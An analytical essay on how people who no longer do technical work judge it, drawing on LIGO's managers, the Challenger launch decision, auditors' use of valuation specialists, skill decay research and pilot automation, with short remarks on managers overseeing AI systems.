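The director of a large scientific project may never have done research in the science that the project serves. Such directors seem to have an impossible task, because they must make technical decisions that the scientists who do contribute to the field will accept and respect (Collins and Sanders 2007, *They give you the keys and say 'drive it!'*). Gary Sanders was himself the project manager of LIGO. From interviews with two directors, Collins and Sanders conclude that managers cope by combining interactional expertise in the new science with referred expertise, which comes from the science they worked in before.

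### What a manager brings from another field

According to *Rethinking Expertise*, referred expertise must start from contributory expertise in another field. The reading notes *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009) give the example of a physicist who runs a telescope project.

Sanders became such a physicist. In *Gary H. Sanders* (Cohen 1998), an interview for the archives of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), he describes helping to build a cyclotron, a small particle accelerator, at his New York high school. He did most of his doctorate in particle physics in Hamburg, with a group that met three times a day, seven days a week, and he says he learned there to plan carefully and check everything. He and Barish later worked on a detector for the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993. Barish took over LIGO the next year and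 brought Sanders in as project manager. Sanders then ran the Thirty Meter Telescope project from 2004 until the beginning of 2021 (Caltech, *Gary Sanders Retires from Managing Thirty Meter Telescope*).

Sanders presumably learned things in particle physics that hold for most big experiments, though he could not have learned there what limits the sensitivity of an interferometer. Problems that look routine can stall a project for a year, teams underestimate how long their own part will take, and an argument that everyone accepted can turn out to be wrong. He would also have learned something about which colleagues to believe when they disagree.

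Such experience has limits even in a manager's own field. After his doctorate, Sanders turned down an invitation to join the next experiment of his supervisor, Samuel Ting, because it was "just the same old thing". The experiment won Ting a share of a Nobel Prize. Sanders is not convinced that he judged badly, since luck played a part, and Cohen mentions that Barish had also tired of some work that later won a Nobel Prize. Barish did better in his argument with Collins about noise, since LIGO's detectors had reached their design sensitivity by late 2005. That is a point in favour of managers from other fields, although Barish also had a staff of specialists to consult.

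### Two kinds of referred expertise

A reviewer in Physics World complained that Collins and Evans had not developed the idea of referred expertise, although their argument depended on it. Collins and Evans argue in their book that scientists have little authority outside their specialisms. The reviewer replied that this would be true only if the general lessons of doing one science were useless in another.

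In 2016 Collins and colleagues divided referred expertise into two kinds. One is technical referred expertise, which is specialist knowledge from one field applied in another, such as a particle physicist's knowledge applied to gravitational waves. It requires at least interactional expertise in the new field, because the person has to fit the two bodies of knowledge together. *Trading Zones Revisited* (2017) gives the example of astrophysicists who joined the gravitational-wave physicists before the first detection. They kept their old expertise and fitted in by learning the new field's language. By contrast, someone who solves a set of equations for a project can follow a formula without knowing what the equations are for, and leave the project's own experts to fit the knowledge together.

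Referred discrimination is a manager's skill at discounting experts who oversell their own approach. It is a kind of meta-expertise and does not require understanding the new science. A skilled manager also knows when to take a strident claim seriously.

The physicist whom the reviewer would choose as a referee doesn't fit either category well. That physicist has not learned the new field's language, so has no technical referred expertise, but would check the mathematics and the handling of data, which is more than assessing the author. Such general competence seems worth having, since finding most of the errors planted in the BMJ's papers required nothing more.

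It is also unclear how to classify managers. Collins and Evans say that managers might be special interactional experts or contributory experts using referred expertise, and that the choice "does not seem to matter very much". They promise to discuss it at greater length in the second part of their article. But when they discuss hard cases on the boundary between the two kinds of expertise in that part, they leave managers out, in a footnote, as "a more complicated case".

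Managers are one of Collins's main examples of people who judge well without doing the work. They are evidence that fluency is enough if their skill comes from talk, but if it depends on having once done some other science, they are evidence that a judge needs practice in some field, though not necessarily the one being judged. The cases of Barish and Sanders don't settle this, because both had been physicists for decades before they came to LIGO. A useful comparison would be with managers who had spent just as long among the physicists but had never done research.

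*Lessons Learned from Sloan Digital Sky Survey Operations* (2008), an account of running a large astronomical survey, describes professional managers as less able than scientists to make well-informed compromises between a project's logistics and its scientific needs, and scientists as usually untrained in management. Another project, the Large Synoptic Survey Telescope, was pairing a scientist with an experienced manager in every management post. The paper gives the opinion of people on one project, who had not yet seen how the pairing worked out, but it suggests that experienced people did not expect a manager to pick up the science from meetings.

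### Do leaders who have done the work get better results?

The management researcher Amanda Goodall has studied whether organisations do better under leaders who have done the organisation's main work. The leaders she studies are mostly former practitioners in the same field, so they are a little closer to the work than Sanders was at LIGO.

*Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (Goodall, 2011) compared the 100 hospitals that U.S. News & World Report ranked highest in each of three specialties (cancer, digestive disorders and heart care). Hospitals whose chief executive was a doctor had quality scores about 25 per cent higher than the others. But better hospitals may find it easier to attract eminent doctors as chief executives, and the scores partly reflected each hospital's reputation among doctors. Because the study compared hospitals at a single moment, it cannot show whether having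 a doctor in charge improved quality.

Sport offers more data and a clearer measure of success. Goodall, Lawrence Kahn and Andrew Oswald (2011), in *Why do leaders matter?*, studied about 15,000 games from the American professional basketball league. Teams whose coach had played in the league for many years finished roughly six places higher, in the 29-team league, than teams whose coach had never played in it. This could be because strong teams hire famous former players, but the link also appeared in a new coach's first season, which makes that explanation less likely. A team that was about to improve anyway could still have chosen a former star.

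In *Expert leaders in a fast-moving environment* (2015), Goodall and Ganna Pogrebna compared Formula One team leaders over six decades. Leaders who had started out as drivers or mechanics did better than professional managers and than engineers with degrees. If leaders helped mainly by judging technical work, the engineers should have done best, since they should be the best judges of a car's design. Former drivers may have helped in some other way, for example by knowing what a driver needs or by earning the team's respect.

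Artz, Goodall and Oswald (2017) studied ordinary workplaces in *Boss Competence and Worker Well-Being*, using data on about 35,000 employees in the United States and Britain. One measure of a supervisor's competence was whether the supervisor could do the employee's job if necessary. Supervisor competence predicted job satisfaction better than any other factor in the study. Employees who stayed in the same job also became more satisfied when their supervisor's competence rose, so the result does not come only from contented people choosing good workplaces. But the employees rated their own supervisors, and happy employees may rate their bosses more kindly.

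These studies give some reason to prefer leaders who have done the work. But they measure hospital scores, wins and satisfaction, which a leader can raise without being better at telling sound work from unsound. Doctors may run good hospitals, for example, because other doctors want to work for them. None of the studies gave leaders work of known quality and counted their mistakes.

In *Make Your Experts Your Leaders*, written for a wider audience, Goodall describes Captain Sullenberger's landing of a crippled Airbus on the Hudson River and concludes, "Deep expertise saved them." It is an odd example for an argument about leaders, because Sullenberger was flying the plane himself and didn't have to decide whether to believe someone else who was.

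### The launch of Challenger

The managers who approved the space shuttle Challenger's last flight had trained as engineers, and they had to decide whom to believe. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after takeoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint.

The evening before the launch, with freezing weather on the way, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, told NASA in a telephone conference that it should not launch below 53°F (12°C). The joint had been at that temperature on the coldest previous launch, after which the engineers had found more soot beyond the seals than ever before.

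Managers at the NASA centre responsible for the boosters attacked this reasoning. They argued that the evidence on temperature was inconclusive, because gas had also got past an O-ring on a launch at 75°F. Thiokol's people asked for a break to confer. During it, the senior manager present told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided to recommend launching. They did not poll the engineers, two of whom had kept objecting.

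The numbers that would have helped the engineers were available. The discussion had dealt with the seven flights on which O-rings had suffered damage, and these ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage. Of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, three had damage. All four flights at 63°F or colder had it. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the 24 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been

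(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003

or about 1 in 300. Nobody needed to know how rubber behaves in the cold to ask about the undamaged flights. Anyone who had done experimental work in another field might have thought of it, which is just what referred expertise is supposed to provide, but neither the managers nor the engineers presented the comparison that night.

The engineers also had knowledge that was harder to put into a chart. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the joint, had examined the seals after the cold launch a year earlier and seen the blackened grease. The NASA managers wanted more numbers than he had. He told the commission that he could not quantify his concern, but knew that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base".

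In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that the managers went wrong by following their organisation's rules, and rejects the popular explanation that they knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. She starts in 1981, when engineers first found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring. Each time they found damage, engineers and managers analysed it, agreed that the risk was acceptable and flew again, and each safe return made the next instance easier to accept. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. Thiokol's engineers had taken part in it, so when they argued against launching on the last evening, they were contradicting their own earlier assessments, and their argument fell short of the usual standard of proof.

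Lund's behaviour supports this reading. He had backed the engineers earlier that evening, but about half an hour later he recommended launching, having learned nothing new about O-rings. Thiokol usually had to show that a booster was ready to fly. Lund told the commission that NASA's questions had instead led the company to look for proof that the booster would fail, and it could find none. More technical knowledge would probably not have protected him, because he had changed his mind about the burden of proof.

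Ignorance still played some part, since the managers had not seen what Boisjoly had seen and gave it too little weight. They also seem to have failed at referred discrimination. Managers learn to discount engineers who push their own solution, but Thiokol's engineers were asking for a delay that their employer had strong commercial reasons to avoid, and people who argue against their employer's interest deserve a more careful hearing.

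An engineering background also did not give managers a realistic idea of how wrong an estimate can be. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. Working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100 and management at about 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost the shuttle on two of them, or about 1 in 68.

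### Managing AI systems

A manager who moved from supervising people to supervising AI systems could still use some of this experience. They could ask about the undamaged flights when reading a report that an AI system has written, and ask whether anyone has tested a design in the conditions where people will use it. Someone who has watched several projects overrun will also be suspicious of a tidy schedule, whether a person or an AI system produced it.

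Referred discrimination would be much less useful for judging AI systems, because it is knowledge of people. Boisjoly's alarm was informative partly because he had a job to lose and because colleagues could compare it with how he usually behaved. An AI system has no career at stake, and years of dealing with ambitious scientists do not teach a manager how far to trust a system that sounds confident. The manager would have to learn this by comparing the system's assessments with what happened, and might have to start again when a new version replaced it. In open-ended work, the results may arrive too late to help.

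Technical referred expertise has a different weakness here, because the manager needs people to learn the new field from. Barish and Sanders could learn about interferometers from the physicists who built them. The Large Synoptic Survey Telescope placed a scientist beside the manager in each post. That arrangement would give a manager of AI systems someone to ask, for as long as scientists still do the work.

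## Auditors who rely on valuation specialists

An auditor is an accountant from an outside firm who examines a company's financial statements and signs an opinion on whether they present its finances fairly. Much of what an auditor checks is a record of something that happened, such as a sale or a payment, but a growing share consists of estimates of what something is worth. Companies produce these estimates with valuation methods that many auditors do not understand well. For the harder estimates, the auditor brings in a valuation specialist, someone who values businesses and assets for a living. The auditor still decides whether to accept the estimate and signs the opinion.

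An auditor's position is therefore close to that of a non-practising judge of expert work. The estimate is open-ended, because nobody can know at the time what the asset will earn. The auditor could not have produced it, but the audit team includes somebody who could have. Auditors are probably not interactional experts in valuation, though. Nobody has tested whether they could pass as valuers in an imitation game, and they are unlikely to succeed because their contact with the field is too occasional. The evidence is about judges who know the field less well than Collins knew gravitational-wave physics, which is presumably true of many managers too.

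### A loss that depends on one percentage point

Suppose a company's accounts carry one of its business units at a book value of 150 million. The company has to test whether the unit is still worth that much and, if not, record the difference as a loss. It expects the unit to earn 10 million next year and those earnings to grow by 3 per cent a year indefinitely.

Money that arrives later is worth less than money today, so a valuer reduces each year's earnings by a discount rate, the yearly return that an investor would demand for taking the risk. At 9 per cent, the unit is worth 10/1.09 + 10.3/1.09² + 10.609/1.09³ and so on, in millions. This endless series has a simple sum:

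value = E / (r − g)

Here E is next year's earnings, r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate. A discount rate of 9 per cent gives 10 / 0.06, or 166.7 million, and the company records no loss. A rate of 10 per cent gives 10 / 0.07, or 142.9 million, and the company has to record a loss of 7.1 million. It has to record a loss at any discount rate above 9.67 per cent.

For a business without debt, valuers often set the rate like this:

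discount rate = risk-free rate + beta × market premium

The risk-free rate is what a safe government bond pays, and the market premium is the extra return that investors expect from shares. Beta measures how strongly the value of a business moves with the stock market. If the risk-free rate is 4 per cent and the premium 5 per cent, a beta of 1.0 gives a discount rate of 9 per cent and a beta of 1.2 gives 10 per cent. The unit has no share price, so the valuer has to estimate its beta from similar listed companies. Counting a few volatile companies as similar can therefore determine whether the company reports a loss.

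| Part of the estimate | What an auditor can check | What takes a valuer |
|---|---|---|
| The calculation | Whether the arithmetic is right | Whether a formula that assumes steady growth suits this business |
| Earnings of 10 million | Whether the figure agrees with the budget, past results and signed contracts | Whether a buyer would expect the same earnings |
| Growth of 3 per cent | Whether it matches the company's other forecasts and published ones for the industry | Whether a business of this kind could grow that fast indefinitely |
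| Discount rate of 9 per cent | Whether the bond rate and the betas match their published sources | Which companies are similar, and how to adjust for differences in size and debt |

An auditor could do everything in the middle column without learning whether the rate should be 9 or 10 per cent.

### What the standards require

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies and inspects the firms that audit them. Its standard on estimates, *AS 2501*, gives auditors three ways to test an estimate, which they can combine. They can test how the company arrived at it, work out an estimate of their own, or look at what happened afterwards. There is usually no sale to check against, but if the company sold the unit for 140 million a few weeks after the end of its financial year, the auditor would have an outcome check, provided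 the price reflected conditions at the year's end.

An auditor who tests the company's own process has to decide whether its important assumptions are reasonable, "both individually and in combination". For the most critical estimates, the auditor also has to understand how management examined the effect of changing the assumptions. Auditors who work out a range of their own must make sure it contains only reasonable values. Even then, the range may not settle the matter, because if every rate from 9 to 10 per cent is reasonable, the unit is worth between 143 and 167 million, and the book value lies inside that range.

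The PCAOB's *AS 1210* covers specialists whom an audit firm hires from outside, and similar rules cover those on its own staff. The auditor must assess the specialist's qualifications, experience, reputation and independence from the company, and agree in writing what the specialist will do. The auditor must then review the report, checking whether its conclusions are consistent with the specialist's results, the other evidence and what the auditor knows about the company. Much of this involves judging the specialist instead of the work, as the FAA does with its deputised engineers.

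The auditor need not redo the specialist's work, as the PCAOB's *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025), a guide by its inspection staff, states explicitly for specialists who work for the company. The guide also acknowledges that auditors typically lack a specialist's expertise and that the work "often is not entirely transparent" to them. Yet the auditor must still evaluate whether the company specialist's methods are appropriate and the main assumptions reasonable, which means answering questions from the right-hand column of the table. In practice the auditor has to get the answers from a second specialist and check that they fit with everything else in the file. This check would reveal that a valuer had used the wrong sales figures, but not that the valuer had chosen similar companies poorly, if nothing else in the file contradicted the choice.

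These rules were still in force in 2026. According to the PCAOB's project histories, the board adopted the standard on estimates in December 2018 and the SEC approved it in July 2019. The rules on specialists have applied to financial years ending on or after 15 December 2020. The PCAOB's website lists a review of how both have worked.

Most other countries use the International Standards on Auditing or national rules that follow them. The revised standard on estimates, ISA 540, applies to financial years starting on or after 15 December 2019 and offers much the same three approaches. It also requires auditors to review how the company's earlier estimates turned out, which gives a late check on the people who make its estimates. Under ISA 620, auditors who use an expert remain solely responsible for the opinion.

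### Checking the estimate one piece at a time

Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015), in *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, interviewed 24 very experienced auditors to find out why problems with estimates persisted after years of effort by firms and regulators. They found that auditors tended to verify the separate parts of management's estimate instead of analysing it as a whole, and they attribute this to institutional pressures. An auditor can document the clear result of checking a component more easily than an opinion that the whole estimate looks too optimistic.

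In the example, an auditor who checks each assumption separately can miss their combined effect. Suppose a careful valuer would use a discount rate of 10 per cent and growth of 3 per cent, so that the company should record the loss of 7.1 million. Management uses 9.75 and 3.25 per cent. Each differs from the valuer's figure by a quarter of a point, so an auditor who allows half a point either way will accept both. Either change alone would give a value of 148.1 million and leave a loss of 1.9 million. Together they give 10 / 0.065, or 153.8 million, and the loss disappears. An auditor who looked at the two together would notice that both differences favour the company.

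In arguing for the standard on estimates, the PCAOB also warned that auditors could anchor on management's figure and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it. Testing management's process encourages this, because the auditor starts from management's number and looks for reasons to reject it.

Auditors can get better at judging estimates without learning to value businesses. In a separate experiment, reported in *Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates*, Griffith, Hammersley and colleagues (2015) changed the frame of mind in which auditors approached an estimate. Those auditors were better at using contradictory information from other parts of the audit and at identifying unreasonable estimates. Further analysis indicated that they were thinking differently, not just working harder. Some of the auditors' weakness therefore comes from how they approach the task, although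 the experiment does not show how much weakness remains when they approach it well.

### Whose call is it?

For *The erosion of jurisdiction*, Smith-Lacroix, Durocher and Gendron (2012) interviewed Canadian accountants and concluded that market-value accounting made it harder for auditors to feel, and to be, in control of their own expertise. Auditors who bring in valuation specialists gain the expertise they need but have to share control with the specialists.

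Emily Griffith, an accounting researcher who co-wrote both 2015 studies, examined that division closely in her doctoral dissertation, *The Role of Valuation Specialists in Auditing Complex Estimates* (Griffith, 2014). She interviewed 28 auditors with long experience of working with valuation specialists. The specialists did many of the hardest and most important parts of the work, and the auditors drew the final conclusion. The auditors depended on work that they could not understand or review in the way they did the rest of the audit file. They also tended to make the specialists' work fit the view the audit team already held.

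She extended the study in *Auditors, Specialists, and Professional Jurisdiction in Audits of Fair Values* (Griffith, 2020), which adds interviews with 14 specialists. She describes a one-sided competition in which auditors defend their authority over the estimate and only partly accept what the specialists tell them. In her view, auditors use specialists "to create comfort, but not insight". People who agree to an interview may have more complaints than average, but auditors themselves described this tendency, which does not flatter them.

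Under AS 1210, when a specialist's findings conflict with the rest of the evidence, the auditor should do more work or ask the specialist to do more. That makes sense if the specialist has made a mistake. But the auditor decides what the rest of the evidence shows, so the rule may encourage auditors to have a specialist who disagrees redo the work until the conflict goes away.

Griffith describes an extreme case in *Auditors, Don't Underestimate Your Valuation Specialist*, an article for a general audience. The audit partner responsible for New Century, an American lender that made risky mortgage loans and went bankrupt in 2007, ignored warnings from the audit firm's own specialists.

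Specialists often attach caveats to otherwise clean results, which members of the audit team do not do in their own papers. In her dissertation experiments, auditors evaluated a biased estimate. Those who thought the client less credible made better judgements when the specialist's work contained a caveat. Those who thought the client more credible needed the caveat most, but they discounted it and judged the biased estimate more reasonable.

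*When Do Auditors Use Specialists' Work to Improve Problem Representations* (Griffith 2018) reports two experiments on whether auditors notice troubling patterns among an estimate's assumptions, such as the two small departures in the example. Auditors find this hard because they know little about valuation. A remark in the specialist's work pointing to aggressive assumptions helped them understand the problem and judge the estimate better, but only when something else, such as higher risk, motivated them to take the remark in. Auditors without that motivation had the remark in front of them too, so ignorance of valuation does not fully explain their failure to use it.

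Gold, Kadous and Leiby (2024), in *Does Status Equal Substance?*, found that a high-status specialist can make auditors more willing to challenge a client, because the specialist is a strong ally in the argument. The auditors seemed to know that they were relying more on the specialist's influence than on competence. That can lead to the right result, but a prominent specialist would have the same influence when wrong, and an obscure one would have less even when right.

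Other research finds that auditors rely on specialists too much. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, note that some studies show auditors failing to test the data and assumptions behind a specialist's figures, while others show them ignoring the specialist. The same auditor might do both, accepting a convenient figure without testing it and finding reasons to doubt an inconvenient one. Nobody seems to have tested that explanation directly.

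### What happens in difficult audits

Cannon and Bedard (2017) used data from real audits in *Auditing Challenging Fair Value Measurements*. Their data come closer to showing how often a specialist's work changes a company's accounts, which interviews and experiments do not show. They asked about fair value estimates (roughly, what an asset would sell for) that had been hard to audit, and followed each from the first risk assessment to any change in the accounts.

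Auditors were more likely to use a specialist when the risk was higher and when the client had used one. Cannon and Bedard found that the specialists' procedures identified more problems than any other procedures. This is the best evidence that practising valuers find problems auditors miss, although auditors also use valuers for the estimates with the most problems to find.

When auditors found problems, they discussed a correction with the client more often, but clients rarely entered one in their accounts. Only better supporting evidence and a wider spread of problems explained corrections that reduced reported profit. Lingering concern about uncertainty prompted discussion but does not appear to have been enough to change the number. Boisjoly's worry about the cold had the same weakness at the Challenger conference, because he could not quantify it. A company can always reply that its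 rate is within the reasonable range, and an auditor who cannot argue about comparable companies will find that hard to answer.

A low number of corrections does not prove that auditors gave way. Some clients will have answered the auditor's concern with better evidence, and others may have chosen more cautious figures because they expected a specialist to review them.

### What inspectors find

PCAOB inspectors review parts of selected audits. They report a serious deficiency, called a Part I.A finding, when they believe that a firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. According to Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, inspectors found serious deficiencies in 23 per cent of the 780 audits they reviewed in 2025, down from 38 per cent in 2024. The rate fell from 20 to 8 per cent at the Big Four firms, which audit companies worth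 about 80 per cent of the American stock market, but rose from 24 to 26 per cent at foreign firms in the global networks.

These rates cover every area of an audit, so they do not show how often auditors fail on estimates, but reports on individual firms give a partial answer. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that testing an estimate was among the most common serious deficiencies at BDO and Grant Thornton, the two largest American firms outside the Big Four. Inspectors faulted 10 of 29 audits at BDO and 9 of 27 at Grant Thornton. In some areas that involve a lot of valuation, the numbers were small. At PwC, for example, inspectors reviewed the accounting for business takeovers in 15 audits and faulted one. Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, so the rates overstate the problem across all audits.

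The 2025 guide on specialists describes auditors who filed the company specialist's report without evaluating it, and others who did not call in a specialist when they lacked the skill themselves. Some checked the financial data behind an estimate but not the other data, such as the geological data behind an oil company's reserves. Evaluating a specialist's method can be difficult, but filing a report unread is a failure of diligence, and so is not checking a list of employees.

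The fall in deficiencies may not reflect better auditing alone. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), the recent trend suggested a Big Four deficiency rate of 14 to 17 per cent. The rate instead fell from 20 to 8 per cent, and the article puts the odds of that happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. Over the same period, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Audit firms can also contest draft findings in private. The article acknowledges that its suspicion is speculative, and the firms have another explanation. EY, whose rate fell from 28 to 5 per cent, credits a billion-dollar investment in technology and staff.

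Regulators elsewhere do not report a similar fall. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* describes a survey by the international forum of audit regulators, in which the share of inspected audits with at least one finding rose in 2025, continuing an increase that began after 2022. The surveys count findings differently, so the contrast does not show that American inspectors have become lenient, but it is a reason to treat the American improvement as uncertain.

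### Do specialists, lawsuits and inspectors make up for the auditor's limits?

A defender of the system could say that no single person needs every skill. Specialists know valuation, the threat of lawsuits makes auditors listen to them, and inspectors catch the firms that don't listen. The defender could also point to the results. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), published by the Center for Audit Quality, which speaks for the profession, stresses that a deficiency in an audit is not an error in the company's accounts. Of the 312 inspected audits at the six largest firms, only one led to a restatement, in which a company withdraws and corrects its published figures.

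Barr-Pulliam, Zimmerman and colleagues (2023), in *Auditors' Use of In-House Specialists*, analysed PCAOB inspection data from 2006 to 2018. Audits that used the firm's own specialists had more deficiencies, but the clients were no more likely to restate their accounts. Specialists tend to work on the largest and most complicated clients, which probably accounts for at least some of the extra deficiencies. Those clients' accounts may also carry more risk to begin with, in which case a similar restatement rate could mean that the specialists are helping.

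But restatements are a poor check on estimates. If the company in the example uses 9 per cent and sells the unit three years later for 120 million, it can say that the market changed. It would be hard to prove that 10 per cent had been the right rate on the day, and both rates may have been defensible. Companies restate when somebody can show that the accounts were wrong, so an auditor could accept the more flattering assumption every year without causing a restatement.

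*When does utilizing valuation specialists reduce auditors' litigation risk?* reports experiments in which mock jurors were less likely to find auditors negligent over an aggressive estimate if the auditors had used a specialist. An external specialist protected auditors better than one on the firm's staff, because jurors thought an outsider was more independent of the client. This protection gives auditors a good reason to hire specialists, which fits Griffith's phrase about comfort, but less reason to act on a specialist's caveat unless they expect a jury to read it.

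The threat of punishment has also weakened. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026), the PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions against auditors in 2025, down from 51 in 2024, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million.

Even at full strength, the three safeguards are not separate chances to catch an error, because the specialist's warning has to go through the auditor. Suppose, with invented figures, that specialists spot 80 of every 100 overstated estimates and auditors act on half of the warnings, so the company corrects 40. If specialists spot 90, the company corrects 45. If auditors instead act on three-quarters of the original 80 warnings, it corrects 60. Inspectors arrive after the auditor has signed, see only a sample of audits, and mainly check whether the file contains enough evidence.

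The defence is still partly right, since specialists do find problems and auditors without them would presumably find fewer. Audit firms seem to be better at bringing in a practitioner's knowledge than at getting auditors to use it, and the second problem would remain if the adviser were an AI critic instead of a valuer. To address it, firms could have specialists comment on the assumptions in combination, ask auditors to record why they set a caveat aside, and send unresolved disagreements to somebody who does not depend on the client's goodwill.

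## Does judgement last after practice stops?

Valuers who advise auditors still value businesses, and most journal reviewers still do research. But many people who approve technical work stopped doing it years ago, and many more will be in that position if they hand their own work to AI. Whether these lapsed practitioners can still judge depends on which abilities they have lost. In a colonoscopy, where a camera on a flexible tube shows the inside of the bowel, the doctor does the work by steering the tube and removing growths, and also has to recognise small, flat growths on the screen. A senior doctor who reviews a recording of the procedure rates the work by deciding whether the examination was thorough. Someone who stops practising may lose these abilities at different speeds, and most research covers only doing and recognising.

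### How quickly people lose a skill

*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) describes an influential 1998 review of skill loss by Arthur and colleagues. The review combined 189 results from 53 articles, comparing people's performance at the end of training with their performance after a period without practice. People lost almost nothing within a day, but after more than a year they had lost about 1.3 standard deviations, enough to take an average performer down to around the bottom tenth of the newly trained group. However, only three of the results covered more than a year, and about half covered a week or less.

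Tatel repeated the analysis with many more studies, but included only skills that involve movement. According to the published version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), people lost about 0.08 standard deviations of accuracy a month. They had lost half of their gains from training after roughly 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed.

These rates are a poor guide to how much skill a laboratory head has lost fifteen years after their last experiment. At 0.08 standard deviations a month, the loss would reach 14 standard deviations by then, which is impossible, so it must slow down at some point. Only 14 of the 493 gaps in practice that Tatel analysed were longer than a year, and Tatel excluded the two longest, of five and ten years, from the calculation. Many of the people tested had only just learned the skill, while a lapsed practitioner may have used it for decades.

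Older experiments suggest that people keep part of a skill even after decades without practice. Early in the twentieth century, a researcher named Hill learned to type over five months of daily practice, then tested how fast he could relearn it after 25 years and again after 50, when he was over 80. People in experiments like this could not match their old performance at first, but they relearned the skill in less time than it first took to learn.

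Tatel left out tests of recognition, because someone who recognises a correct performance may be unable to produce one. For example, a surgeon whose hands have slowed may still see that a colleague is cutting in the wrong place.

Studies of what students remember give some evidence that judgement lasts after practice stops. In tests 4 and 11 months after a course, students had lost more of what they had to recall unprompted than of what they only had to recognise or understand. Conway, Cohen and Stanhope tested 373 former students of a cognitive psychology course. Their memory for researchers' names and for concepts fell for about three years and then levelled off above chance, but their memory for research methods did not vary with the time since the course. The finding about methods is encouraging for lapsed researchers, because general knowledge of methods was enough to find most of the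 errors that the BMJ planted in its papers. But scoring above chance on a memory test is much easier than finding a fault that nobody has pointed out.

### Pilots who let the computer fly

Airline pilots still work, but they leave much of the flying to automatic systems, which they supervise. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

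The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, although only two said they even sometimes practised without the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. When they arrived at the airport without either, they strayed from 7 of 48 assigned speeds, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant.

They did worse at navigating by radio beacons without the flight computer, which none of them had been practising. Only one of the 16 made no significant errors. Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach, and seven were off by two nautical miles or more in judging where to abandon a landing. Nearly all could still work the radio equipment. They went wrong because they did not continually check the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next.

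Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail, having secretly disabled the system that would have warned the pilots.

| Fault | Said that something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Worked out the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 100% | 69% | 81% |
| Compass heading wrong | 94% | 63% | 56% |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% |

The pilots noticed a problem in 47 of 48 cases, but often failed to follow it up. All five who did not check the other altimeters flew off their assigned altitude. Even in the airspeed failure, which nearly everyone diagnosed, 15 of the 16 slowed down until the stall warning went off. A judge of technical work needs the skills the pilots were weaker at, since noticing that a design looks odd is of little use to someone who cannot find out why.

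The experiment doesn't prove that the pilots had lost these skills, because Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for them and no comparison group that had always navigated by hand. Some of the pilots may never have been good at it. The results are consistent with a 1971 study in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots and retested them after four months without flying. Those pilots kept their control of the aircraft but lost much of their grasp of procedures.

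Pilots whose minds wandered more during the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that whether pilots keep their thinking skills may depend on how closely they follow what the automation is doing. If so, a manager who works through an AI system's reasoning might keep better judgement than one who reads only its conclusions. But pilots whose minds wander in a simulator may also be worse navigators for other reasons.

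### Players, watchers and gymnastics judges

Sport allows a more direct comparison between doing and watching. In *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players*, Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues showed films of free throws to ten professional players, ten "expert watchers" (five coaches and five sports journalists) and ten students who had never played. Each film stopped at one of ten points, the earliest less than half a second in, while the ball was still in the shooter's hands. The viewers then said whether the shot would go in, or that they didn't know.

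| Group | Right | Wrong | Didn't know | Right when they gave an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 67% | 4% | 30% | 95% |
| Coaches and journalists | 44% | 17% | 39% | 72% |
| Novices | 40% | 10% | 49% | 80% |

The players were far more accurate than the coaches and journalists, who spent about as many hours a week watching basketball as the players spent training. The players were already more accurate before the ball left the shooter's hand, so they were evidently reading the shooter's body. The coaches and journalists were no more accurate than the novices, although they seem to have been more willing to commit to an answer. The last column makes the novices look better than they were, because they tended to wait until they could see the ball in flight, which made the question easier.

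Aglioti and colleagues conclude that seeing without doing is not enough for excellence, and they describe the coaches and journalists in the study as having no direct experience of playing. But the coaches had stopped playing an average of 9.4 years earlier, and the journalists may have played too, since the study required that they no longer did. The results combine the two groups, so they do not show whether former players kept any advantage over people who had never played.

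Predicting a free throw is also an odd test of a coach. Coaches have to see what is wrong with a player's technique and how to correct it, and they can watch the shot as often as they like. The experiment measures quick recognition, which probably depends more on recent physical practice than slower judgement does.

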